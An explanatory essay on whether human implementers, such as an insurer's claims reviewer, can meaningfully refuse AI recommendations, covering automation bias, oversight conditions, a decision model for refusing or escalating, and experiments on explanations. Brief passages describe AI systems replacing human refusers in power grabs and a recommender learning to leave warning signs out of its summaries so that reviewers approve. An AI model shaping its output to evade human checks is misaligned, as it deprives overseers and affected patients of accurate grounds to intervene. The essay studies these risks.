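# Giving human implementers enough reasons to refuse an AI recommendation

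## The person who carries out an AI decision, and what refusing requires

Many organisations, including hospitals, benefits offices, insurers and armed forces, use AI systems to recommend some decisions that a person then carries out. This person, the implementer, executes the recommendation or signs it off, and may be a nurse, a caseworker, a claims reviewer or an officer approving a strike. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act treat this kind of human oversight as a safeguard, but it can only work if the implementer can refuse, whether by choosing differently, stopping, or waiting until someone else has looked. To refuse well, the implementer needs a reason to doubt the recommendation and a way to act on that doubt.

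An invented case shows how working conditions can make it hard to refuse an AI recommendation. A health insurer is paying for an 81-year-old man's stay in a nursing facility after a broken hip. On the sixteenth day, a prediction system recommends ending his cover on Friday because most patients like him have gone home by then. The recommendation goes to a claims reviewer who has one minute per case. Her screen shows the man's age, his diagnosis, the proposed date and two buttons, "approve" and "hold". On Tuesday a physiotherapist wrote that he had fallen again, could not manage stairs and lived alone on a second floor, but that note is forty pages into a scanned file. If the reviewer presses "hold", she has to write a justification, and her manager sees how often she holds a case.

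The reviewer implements what the system recommends. Her manager has never heard of this patient but chose the one-minute limit, the two buttons and the rule about justifications. The patient bears the result and may not know that software was involved. Real insurers have faced lawsuits over similar procedures, and people in such disputes can easily look only at the reviewer, who had the least say in how the work was set up.

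### Right and wrong advice, followed and overridden

An override is a recorded decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. Since the recommendation may be right or wrong, and the reviewer may follow or override it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The implementer follows it** | Correct reliance | Over-reliance |
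| **The implementer overrides it** | Detrimental override (under-reliance) | Corrective override |

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong (the top left and bottom right cells). Researchers do not agree on how to measure it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten scored only the final decision, which gives the same score to a reviewer who was already right and one who changed her mind because of sound advice. Another ten recorded the person's decision before showing the advice and scored only the cases where person and machine initially disagreed. Thirteen of the 22 measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. This imbalance is a problem because a reviewer who held every case would show no over-reliance.

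Identifying a person who refuses every recommendation requires two rates. The hit rate is the share of harmful recommendations that a person refuses, and the false-refusal rate is the share of sound recommendations that the same person refuses. Someone who refuses everything scores 100% on both. Nobody can tell from their refusals which patients need more care, and the needless refusals have drawbacks of their own.

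Automation bias means following a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because no alert came. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues produced both kinds of error in one experiment, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They gave 120 senior medical students nine simulated prescribing tasks, each with one dangerous medicine on the list. Three tasks came with correct alerts and three with none. In the other three, the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead.

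The students missed the dangerous medicine in 49% of tasks without alerts, in 8% with correct alerts, and in 78% when the software failed to flag it. They left out the safe medicine in 64% of tasks where an alert wrongly warned against it, compared with 7% without alerts. The software's mistakes misled students even though the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check, and each alert linked to a standard drug reference. These were students in a simulation, so the percentages will not carry over to a working ward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

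If the reviewer approves the wrong Friday date, she commits an error of commission, which she could have avoided by refusing. But if the system is also supposed to flag patients who need a longer stay and it never flags this man, she has no recommendation to refuse. Better ways of refusing can reduce errors of commission, but they do very little about errors of omission like this one, because catching those requires someone to look without being prompted.

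People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject machine advice that is better than the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment. Kahn and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. So as a system improves and makes fewer errors, people become less ready for the ones that remain.

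Whether a person can refuse an AI recommendation depends largely on the time and effort needed to check it independently. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) draws a comparison with Ming dynasty China, where the emperor abolished the office of prime minister in 1380 and kept for himself the right to approve a drafted reply or write a new one. A fluent draft that cited the correct precedents was far easier to approve than to reject, so real power shifted to whoever wrote the drafts. Some checks take much less work than others, so the essay is too strong as a general rule when it holds that verifying an AI-generated diagnosis or legal brief means repeating the machine's work. Working out when a man with a broken hip can safely go home is hard, but finding out whether he fell this week takes seconds if the note is on the screen. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing a similar difference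 in how people use AI advice. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it where checking the output is easy compared with solving the task alone.

### What the reviewer would need

The reviewer needs information that distinguishes this man from other patients with broken hips, and time to use it, if she is to hold his case for a good reason. She also needs the authority and willingness to stop the decision, and an escalation channel, which is a route by which an objection reaches someone who can suspend or change the decision. A decision system has the broader property of contestability if people, including the patient, can challenge its outputs and get them reconsidered.

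Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective oversight depends on four conditions, each of which is necessary and which are enough when all are met. The overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. These conditions cover most of what refusing requires. The invented case can be changed so that the person lacks only one of them at a time.

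Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The reviewer may have an hour, the physiotherapist's note and a manager who welcomes holds, but she lacks causal power if the software automatically releases every held case at midnight. She can reach the right conclusion and press the button, and the cover will still end on Friday. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. An escalation channel that nobody reads is also a pseudo-option.

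If the button works but the note is buried again, she lacks epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the risk, of what the system is doing, and of what will follow if she intervenes. She has full power to stop the decision but no grounds for stopping it for this patient rather than the next. The one-minute limit also restricts what she can find out, because it rules out every check that takes five minutes. It would do so even if time pressure had no psychological effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, notes that the evidence that time pressure increases automation bias is inconsistent.

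Self-control means that the person can choose any of the available actions and follow through. It includes keeping one's attention on the job, which Sterz and colleagues think is nearly impossible in some oversight work because so little happens. Even if the note were on the first screen, the reviewer might look at the word "fell" without taking it in, and approve, if this were her three-hundredth case of the shift. Lyell and colleagues describe something similar in earlier human-factors studies, in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

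A person with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. The reviewer may understand the note but still approve because her bonus depends on a low hold rate. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to generally make people more careful, but they warn that someone who must file a report after each override may let a bad output through if she doubts that her explanation will satisfy anyone. They also give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Although he has knowledge, power and self-control, the applicants would be better off without him.

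In practice the conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. These are self-reported feelings, and a measured loss of knowledge would be stronger evidence, but they suggest that a reviewer whose holds never change the outcome may in time stop seeing it as her job to understand the files.

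Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If so, the reviewer with one minute and a buried note is not responsible for the man's early discharge, or not fully, though her employer may still blame her. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which a human absorbs the blame and a faulty system stays in use.

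The same paper offers a way to judge how much a person contributes to a system's decision. Chiodo and colleagues model the human as an oracle, a term from the theory of computation for an outside source that a machine consults partway through a computation. A consultation counts as a real query only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and an emergency stop does not count. The reviewer's two buttons therefore involve no real query, because the system's output is Friday whatever she thinks, and she can only let it through or block it. If the screen offered her three end dates to choose from, there would be one real query, at the end. If the system prompted her along the way to say whether the man lives alone and can climb stairs, there would be several, and she could also learn something from each question about how the system was reaching its answer.

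Chiodo and colleagues suspect that people who can only say "proceed" or "halt" are especially prone to fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage. That is plausible, but it should not count against the plain stop button, because all this patient needs by Friday is a hold that works.

The four conditions are a conceptual proposal, and each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because an admissions office and a factory robot require different amounts. The conditions help identify why a particular reviewer could not have refused, but predicting whether a given explanation or warning on her screen would change what she does requires experiments.

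### Refusal as a check on power

Refusal can also limit what people in power are able to do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group might use AI to seize a country, starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. This spreads power around, because any of these people may refuse to cooperate. The report calls human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check throughout history, and argues that leaders could escape this check if they could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument to ordinary administration, where officials apply the law with some discretion and police and soldiers can question orders. It argues that states stay aligned with human interests partly because they cannot run without such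 people.

One response is to build the reluctance into the AI systems themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model to behave, asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) cautions that users can often get around an AI system's ethical constraints, and that people disagree about which orders should be refused.

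These arguments concern people whom AI has replaced. The claims reviewer still has her job, but she no longer provides a check if her button does nothing or she never has grounds to press it.

People have often complied with orders they should have refused. At My Lai in Vietnam, much of a company of American soldiers took part in killing somewhere between 175 and 500 people. Most of the villagers they found were old men, women and children. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts how one helicopter crew, led by Hugh Thompson, landed several times to help the villagers and challenged the orders of the officer on the ground. The killing would have been worse without Thompson, but a single crew's intervention is weak evidence that human conscience is a safeguard. Still, the argument from cooperation only requires that enough people refuse at the right point, even if most comply.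 The South Korean commanders who refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024 probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

Refusals can also block decisions that are lawful and good. The bureaucratic friction that Forethought values as a limit on rulers slows a vaccination programme as readily as a purge. Even a principled refusal can bring public values into conflict. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, examines senior commanders who defy an apparently lawful presidential order to protect citizens' liberties, and thereby strain civilian control of the armed forces. The aim is for implementers to refuse more of the decisions they should refuse, without a matching rise in mistaken refusals, and the historical cases give little guidance on how to achieve this.

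A commander in a constitutional crisis or a pilot above a massacre can see that something is wrong, which makes their cases easier than the reviewer's in that respect. The reviewer has a plausible date, an ordinary diagnosis and 299 similar files. A wrong recommendation of this sort can go through thousands of times without looking like an order that a decent person would refuse. Her conscience is of little use to the man with the broken hip until somebody shows her the physiotherapist's note.

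## A model of when a doubt justifies refusing or escalating

Suppose the insurer moves the physiotherapist's latest note to the reviewer's first screen, and she sees the word "fell". She can't be sure that Friday is the wrong date, because some patients fall and go home safely a few days later. Whether she should press "hold" depends on how common harmful recommendations are, how often the warning sign appears with harmful recommendations and with sound ones, and how bad each kind of mistake is. A small decision model combines these quantities.

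Let p be the share of recommendations that are harmful. The reviewer refuses whenever she sees a warning sign. Her hit rate, h, is the share of harmful recommendations that show a warning sign, and her false-refusal rate, f, is the share of sound recommendations that show one. H is the harm from carrying out a harmful recommendation, and R is the harm from refusing a sound one. For illustration, let p be 1%, h 80%, H 10 and R 1, so that an unsafe discharge is ten times as bad as a few unnecessary days in the nursing facility.

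### From a warning sign to a decision

Start with a false-refusal rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 10 are harmful, and 8 of those show the sign. So do about 50 of the 990 sound ones. The reviewer therefore sees about 58 signs, of which 8 are real, and the chance that any one of them marks a harmful recommendation is 13.9%. The general formula for this chance, q, is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

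q = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

If she complies after seeing a sign, her expected loss is qH, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. If she refuses, it is (1 − q)R. Refusing has the lower expected loss when q is greater than R/(R + H), which is 1/11, or 9.1%, in this example. Since q is 13.9%, she should hold the case, even though the hold will probably turn out to be needless.

If the false-refusal rate is instead 10%, about 99 sound recommendations show the sign, q drops to 7.5%, and she should approve. She notices as much of the harm as before, but the word "fell" now appears so often in harmless cases that it no longer justifies a hold.

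Doctors have reasoned about treatment in a similar way since the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value.

### Why a useful reviewer can look obstructive

With a false-refusal rate of 5%, the manager sees 58 holds, and six in seven of them were needless. The eight unsafe discharges the reviewer prevented do not appear in any count, because they never happened. If the manager looks only at overrides, she will think the reviewer is obstructing the work.

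Approving everything would cost 100, because ten harmful recommendations would go through at 10 each. With the reviewer, the two that still go through cost 20 and the needless holds cost about 50, for a total of about 70. If the false-refusal rate were 10%, the total would be 119, and the insurer would do better without a reviewer. The manager cannot tell a useful reviewer from a useless one by counting holds, because someone who held 58 files at random would have the same count but would stop, on average, fewer than one harmful discharge.

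### What a better display has to change

The two rates affect q only through their ratio, h/f. In this example refusal is worthwhile when the ratio is above 9.9, so it is worthwhile when f is 5% (a ratio of 16) but not when f is 10% (a ratio of 8). A new explanation or warning on the screen therefore strengthens the case for refusing only if it raises h/f, so it must appear disproportionately in the harmful cases. A banner on every file reminding staff that the system makes mistakes does not do this. If it raises the hit rate from 40% to 80% and the false-refusal rate from 5% to 10%, each hold is as likely to be right as before. A high ratio is also not enough by itself, since a sign that appears in 8% of harmful cases and 0.5% of sound ones has a ratio of 16 but misses 92% of the harmful cases.

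Signal detection theory separates these two kinds of change. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for errors in AI outputs. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is how readily they report one, given the same apparent evidence. The theory also covers unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which refusals were correct.

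The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is z(h) − z(f), where z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. For the reviewer with rates of 80% and 5%, d′ is about 2.5. If she becomes warier without becoming more sensitive, and catches 90% of harmful recommendations, the theory's simplest version predicts that she will also refuse about 11% of sound ones. Per thousand recommendations, she stops one more unsafe discharge and adds more than 60 needless holds. If she instead becomes more trusting, her total cost can fall to a minimum of about 52, at a hit rate of 63% and a false-refusal rate of 1.5%. So her manager would have some reason to ask her to hold fewer cases. But nearly four in ten harmful recommendations would then get through, and she would need better information to reduce that number without adding needless holds, because greater caution alone would add them.

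In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found that an AI recommendation can change response bias without a detectable change in sensitivity. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, and gave some of them advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme than people working alone, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but knowing more did not prevent the shift. The experiment measured the threshold for accepting a theme, which is only indirectly comparable to a threshold for refusing advice.

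Other experiments suggest that the two rates tend to move together. In an art task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), people who better resisted misleading advice did worse when the advice was correct. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that people followed fewer incorrect suggestions after reading that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than after reading that it was right 80% of the time. But a fall in over-reliance alone could mean that people were warier of all suggestions, not that they were better at spotting the incorrect ones.

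### Human–AI pairs and the better of the two alone

The insurer does worse with the reviewer whose false-refusal rate is 10% than it would with the system alone. Something similar happens on average in experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Human–AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone.

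People working with the AI did better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was stronger. One set of experiments in the sample used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

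*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. It came back in their later review, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find papers and extract the data. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results. They fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, though only 171 results allowed that comparison. The gain over people alone was larger in studies where the AI gave explanations, but those studies may have differed in other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the larger gain.

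People override advice that is better than their own judgment for several reasons. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, they need to feel they are contributing, tend to underestimate the system and prefer human advice, and they usually have little indication of when the AI is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data in which people who disagreed with an AI kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong and 66% of the time when it was right. Standing firm was therefore only slightly stronger evidence of an AI error than the disagreement itself.

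These findings are a poor guide to whether the reviewer should be able to refuse, because a measure such as accuracy counts every error equally. With a false-refusal rate of 5%, she lowers the share of correct decisions from 99% to about 95% but reduces the total cost from 100 to 70. In an experiment that measured accuracy, she would count as a failure. Her task is also easier than that of most participants, because she only has to spot an error and they had to make a complete decision.

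### Escalation as a third option

The reviewer may be able to pass the case to someone else before anything happens. We assume that escalating adds a loss of E = 0.3 for the extra work and delay and, for now, that the second person always gets the answer right. The expected losses are as follows.

| Chance that the recommendation is harmful | Comply | Refuse | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
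| 7.5% | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 13.9% | 1.39 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 8.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

At 7.5%, her doubt is too weak to justify refusing but strong enough to justify escalating. Escalating is also better at 13.9%, where refusing was right only when she had no third option. With these costs, she should comply below 3%, refuse above 70% and escalate in between.

Medicine has the same three zones. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes them as ruling the disease out, investigating further, and treating without more tests. Pauker and Kassirer allowed for an imperfect test, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that the boundaries between the zones then depend on the test's accuracy. Likewise, the range in which escalation makes sense shrinks as the second look becomes less accurate.

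### Where the assumptions fail

The second person will usually make some mistakes too. Berger and colleagues used existing data to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time and its right answers 29% of the time. At those rates, escalating when the chance of harm is 7.5% would cost 0.97, more than complying or refusing. The procedure still beat ordinary AI advice by about 4.5 percentage points on average, mainly because the AI was usually right and the second person often confirmed its answer. In the claims office, a physiotherapist who hears exactly what worried the reviewer might do much better. If she caught 90% of harmful recommendations and stopped only 10% of sound ones, escalation would cost 0.47 and would again be the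 best choice.

The second look also has to be independent. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of people and AI systems do well because the two make different errors, which cancel out. A second reviewer who reads the same AI-written summary is likely to repeat the first one's mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), AI advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was correct, but in more than 10% when two AIs agreed on the same wrong answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed people two AI price assessments of a used car, one from photographs and one from specifications. People followed the advice more when the two agreed, whether it was right or wrong, although agreement did not make it more likely to be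 right.

Escalation also takes time. If the patient's cover ends on Friday before anyone reviews the objection, the reviewer bears E plus the full risk of complying, a total of 1.05 at 7.5%. If the objection suspends the decision, the wait becomes part of E. That may add little for a nursing stay, but an officer who waits for a second opinion on a moving target may in effect have refused.

The costs in the example are exact, but in practice they are open to dispute. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to set the treatment threshold even for that one disease, and it varies with the patient's condition and the doctor's own weighing of risks. If a needless hold costs 2 instead of 1, the reviewer's threshold rises from 9.1% to 16.7%, and holding at 13.9% becomes a mistake. The costs also fall on different people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube,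 Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the perceived costs of errors and interventions affect how people interpret warning signs. If a needless hold damages the reviewer's own standing as much as an unsafe discharge would, her personal threshold is 50%, whatever the patient has at stake.

She also may not know what share of recommendations are harmful. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the sign that was too weak at a false-refusal rate of 10% gives a 14% chance of harm, and she should refuse. People can easily miss such a change. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues gave 48 doctors and final-year medical students an AI whose accuracy fell from 90% to zero over 40 heart recordings, and only six reported noticing the decline without prompting. A person's hit rate can also change. In *Looks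 Fine to Me* (2026), people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in an AI agent's work immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is a large drop in a small sample.

The model also assumes that the system does not select its explanations to avoid raising doubts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback optimises AI-generated research to appear correct to human judges. Similarly, if the insurer trained its system on which recommendations reviewers approved, the system could learn to leave falls out of its summaries. If the hit rate dropped to 20% and the false-refusal rate stayed at 5%, the chance of harm in a file with no warning sign would rise from 0.2% to 0.8%, close to the 1% she would assume without looking. She would see fewer warnings even though the files without one had become riskier.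 The physiotherapist's own note is a safer source for the warning, as long as the system neither writes it nor decides whether she sees it.

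## Experiments on explanations and second opinions

In several experiments, explanations made people more willing to follow advice whether it was right or wrong, so the hit rate fell along with the false-refusal rate. An insurer might show its reviewers the reasons for each recommended discharge date to help them catch unsafe dates, but the reviewers could then catch fewer of them.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention such as an explanation improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made it worse, and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, who may respond differently from a nurse or a claims reviewer with years of practice. The results differ partly because "explanation" covers several kinds of information, not all of which help show whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

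### What each kind of explanation could reveal

Here is what the reviewer might see in the case of the man with the broken hip.

| Kind of explanation | What appears on the screen | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | "Hip fracture" and "day 16" in colour | The system gave weight to something irrelevant, or none to something important |
| Written rationale | A paragraph on why the man can go home on Friday | A false statement about him, or a gap in the reasoning |
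| Source evidence | The physiotherapist's note from Tuesday | A conflict between the recommendation and the record |
| Counter-argument | The case for a longer stay | A fact or an option missing from the recommendation |
| Reasons from a second system | Another assessment, with its grounds | A mistake that the second system does not share |

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways of computing highlights. One of them deletes a word from the input and measures how much the output changes. If deleting "lives alone" barely changes the date, the reviewer learns that the system gave those words little weight. But highlights cannot show her a note that the system never received.

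A written rationale is easier to read, but it may not describe how the system reached its recommendation. Sun therefore separates faithfulness (whether an explanation matches the system's actual computation) from plausibility (whether it makes sense to a reader) and utility (whether it helps the reader do something). An unfaithful rationale may still help the reviewer if it contains a claim she can check, such as that the man can climb stairs. But a rationale may be faithful and still useless to her if it only states that most patients with broken hips have gone home by the sixteenth day, which is true but leaves out the man's fall.

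Source evidence describes the patient, and someone other than the AI system usually wrote it. A counter-argument or second assessment may also add new facts about the patient, but an AI system can produce either from the same incomplete file.

### Separate assessments and written reasons

Mishra and colleagues tested two of these additions in an experiment on used-car prices. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, and excluded professional dealers. Each participant looked at 16 real listings and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three independent car experts had supplied the right answers.

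GPT-5.1, a language model, assessed every car in three separate runs, using only the photographs, only the specifications, or both. The assessment based on both served as the recommendation, and the researchers chose listings so that it was right 75% of the time. One group of 60 saw only this recommendation. Another also saw the two partial assessments, a third saw the recommendation with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three assessments, each with an explanation.

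| What people saw | Hit rate | False-refusal rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 44% | 32% | 62% |
| With partial assessments | 36% | 28% | 63% |
| With a written explanation | 40% | 28% | 64% |
| With both | 35% | 23% | 67% |

Adherence to correct advice rose from 67.8% with the plainest display to 77.4% with the richest, so the false-refusal rate fell from 32.2% to 22.6%. Overrides of wrong advice also fell, from 43.8% to 35.4%, because people were mostly just agreeing more. Their sensitivity, d′, rose from about 0.3 to about 0.4, compared with 2.5 for the useful reviewer in the decision model.

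The drop in the hit rate across the four groups was not statistically significant. But when Mishra and colleagues pooled the groups, they found that showing the partial assessments significantly reduced the hit rate, from 41.9% to 35.8%. Written explanations had somewhat better results. They raised adherence to correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, and the drop in the hit rate, from 40.0% to 37.7%, was not statistically significant.

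Altogether, participants overrode 30.5% of the recommendations, including correct ones that made up 20.8% of the total. Since three-quarters of the recommendations were correct, overriding the same number at random would have raised the second figure to about 22.9%, so participants did a little better than random. Every group would still have made more correct decisions by accepting every recommendation.

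Whether the richest display helped depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Per thousand recommendations, it prevented about 72 needless refusals and let through about 21 more wrong recommendations. If a wrong recommendation does more than about 3.4 times the harm of a needless refusal, the display made things worse even though it raised accuracy. In the claims example, an unsafe discharge is ten times as bad as a needless hold. The exact break-even point is uncertain because the change in the hit rate is uncertain.

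For cars where the photographs and the specifications led to the same answer, showing people this uninformative agreement cut the hit rate from 37.5% to 25.0%. For cars where they led to different answers, the hit rate stayed at about 46% whether or not people saw the disagreement. Nobody had told the participants what a disagreement meant, and they never learned whether their decisions were correct, so they had little chance to find out. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the partial assessments only when they conflict and explaining the conflict. This might help, but only in a system where conflict predicts mistakes.

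### Highlighted words and suspected bias

Some explanations make people refuse AI recommendations more often without making them better at judging when to refuse. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga, Jakob Schoeffer and Niklas Kühl in which people read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer and highlighted the words that supported it. Some participants saw highlighted words about the job, such as "research", while others saw highlighted words connected with gender, such as "she". Both groups received the same recommendations.

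The experiment compared two kinds of highlighting with no highlighting. People overrode 4.5 percentage points more recommendations when they saw gendered words highlighted than with the other kind of highlighting, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than the others, and neither kind of highlighting made decisions more accurate than no highlighting did.

De-Arteaga concludes that the explanations made decisions neither better nor fairer, though the result on fairness depends on the measure. Gendered highlights narrowed the gap between the error rates for men and women, but only because people overrode more of the recommendations that fitted a stereotype, including correct ones. For example, a woman who was a teacher became more likely to be labelled a professor.

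A highlighted "she" is a reason to suspect the system, and perhaps to complain about it, but it is poor evidence that this particular answer is wrong. The same would be true if the claims reviewer's screen highlighted "age 81". She might object to the use of age and hold the case, then hold every other case involving an old patient, without knowing any better which ones needed more care.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result from a smaller experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole. They built the profiles from American criminal records and assigned each criminal history to imaginary men and women of different races, so that differences in the record could not explain differences in treatment. Participants decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with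 recommendations plus a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias.

Decisions made with the charts showed less ethnic and sex bias than decisions people made alone. The improvement was marginal compared with decisions made with only the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced. The researchers had also generated the bias figures at random, so the charts could not have shown anyone which recommendations were wrong. The charts may have reminded people to watch for bias in their own judgment. That could be useful in a parole office, but it would not help a reviewer who is missing a fact they need.

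Past cases may be more informative than highlights. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared the two by having participants think aloud during two prediction tasks. It reports that feature-based explanations increased over-reliance and did not improve decisions. Example-based explanations led to better decisions, and people using them outperformed both the AI and people working alone. An example gives the reader something to compare with the case at hand. If the claims reviewer saw the records of three earlier patients who had fallen in their second week, including how long each had stayed, she could consider whether this man resembled them.

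### Reasons that read well

Language models can now write a fluent rationale for any recommendation, and the largest reported drop in a hit rate comes from an experiment with such rationales. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, receives hundreds of applications a year. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 of these applications. Some evaluators worked without AI, some received a recommendation to pass or reject, and some received the recommendation with a written rationale.

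Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations than evaluators without it, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales to the recommendations increased compliance but did not improve decisions. People followed most readily when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, though a rationale can be both when the recommendation is wrong.

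Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave more specific figures in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* for cases where the AI wrongly recommended rejecting a good proposal. Evaluators who saw only the recommendation overrode it 80% of the time, compared with 40% for those who also saw a rationale. Ayoubi gave no matching rates for proposals that deserved rejection, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from evaluators agreeing more with the AI in general. Proposals also counted as good if a panel of experts rated them highly, and experts can be wrong about unconventional ideas.

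Still, halving the hit rate for one kind of error is a large effect, and it occurred when experienced people were screening real applications. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a version of the paper that blames the rationales for "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". That version credits the improvement only to the bare recommendations, whereas the 2025 abstract reports that both groups with AI did better than people alone.

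The insurer could ask for duller explanations, but persuasive language is probably not the whole problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of persuasive language on 320 people, who predicted either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone, or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

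The neutral explanations were enough to raise reliance significantly. Reliance tapered off with the most persuasive ones, perhaps because exaggerated language put people off. Accuracy did not change. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This happened even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been correct, which few claims reviewers do.

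About 30% of participants did better than the AI when they saw only its prediction, and 31% did when they also saw a neutral explanation. With the two persuasive versions, 23% and 24% did better, but these differences could be due to chance. The extreme version also made people slower. Neutral wording therefore looks a little safer than persuasive wording, but most participants who saw it still did no better than the AI.

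### Evidence and the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer an older explanation of when reasons help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task alone and the ease of accepting the answer. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as the task, so it was understandable when people skipped the checking. For example, to verify a written reason for an answer about a passage, a person has to read the passage.

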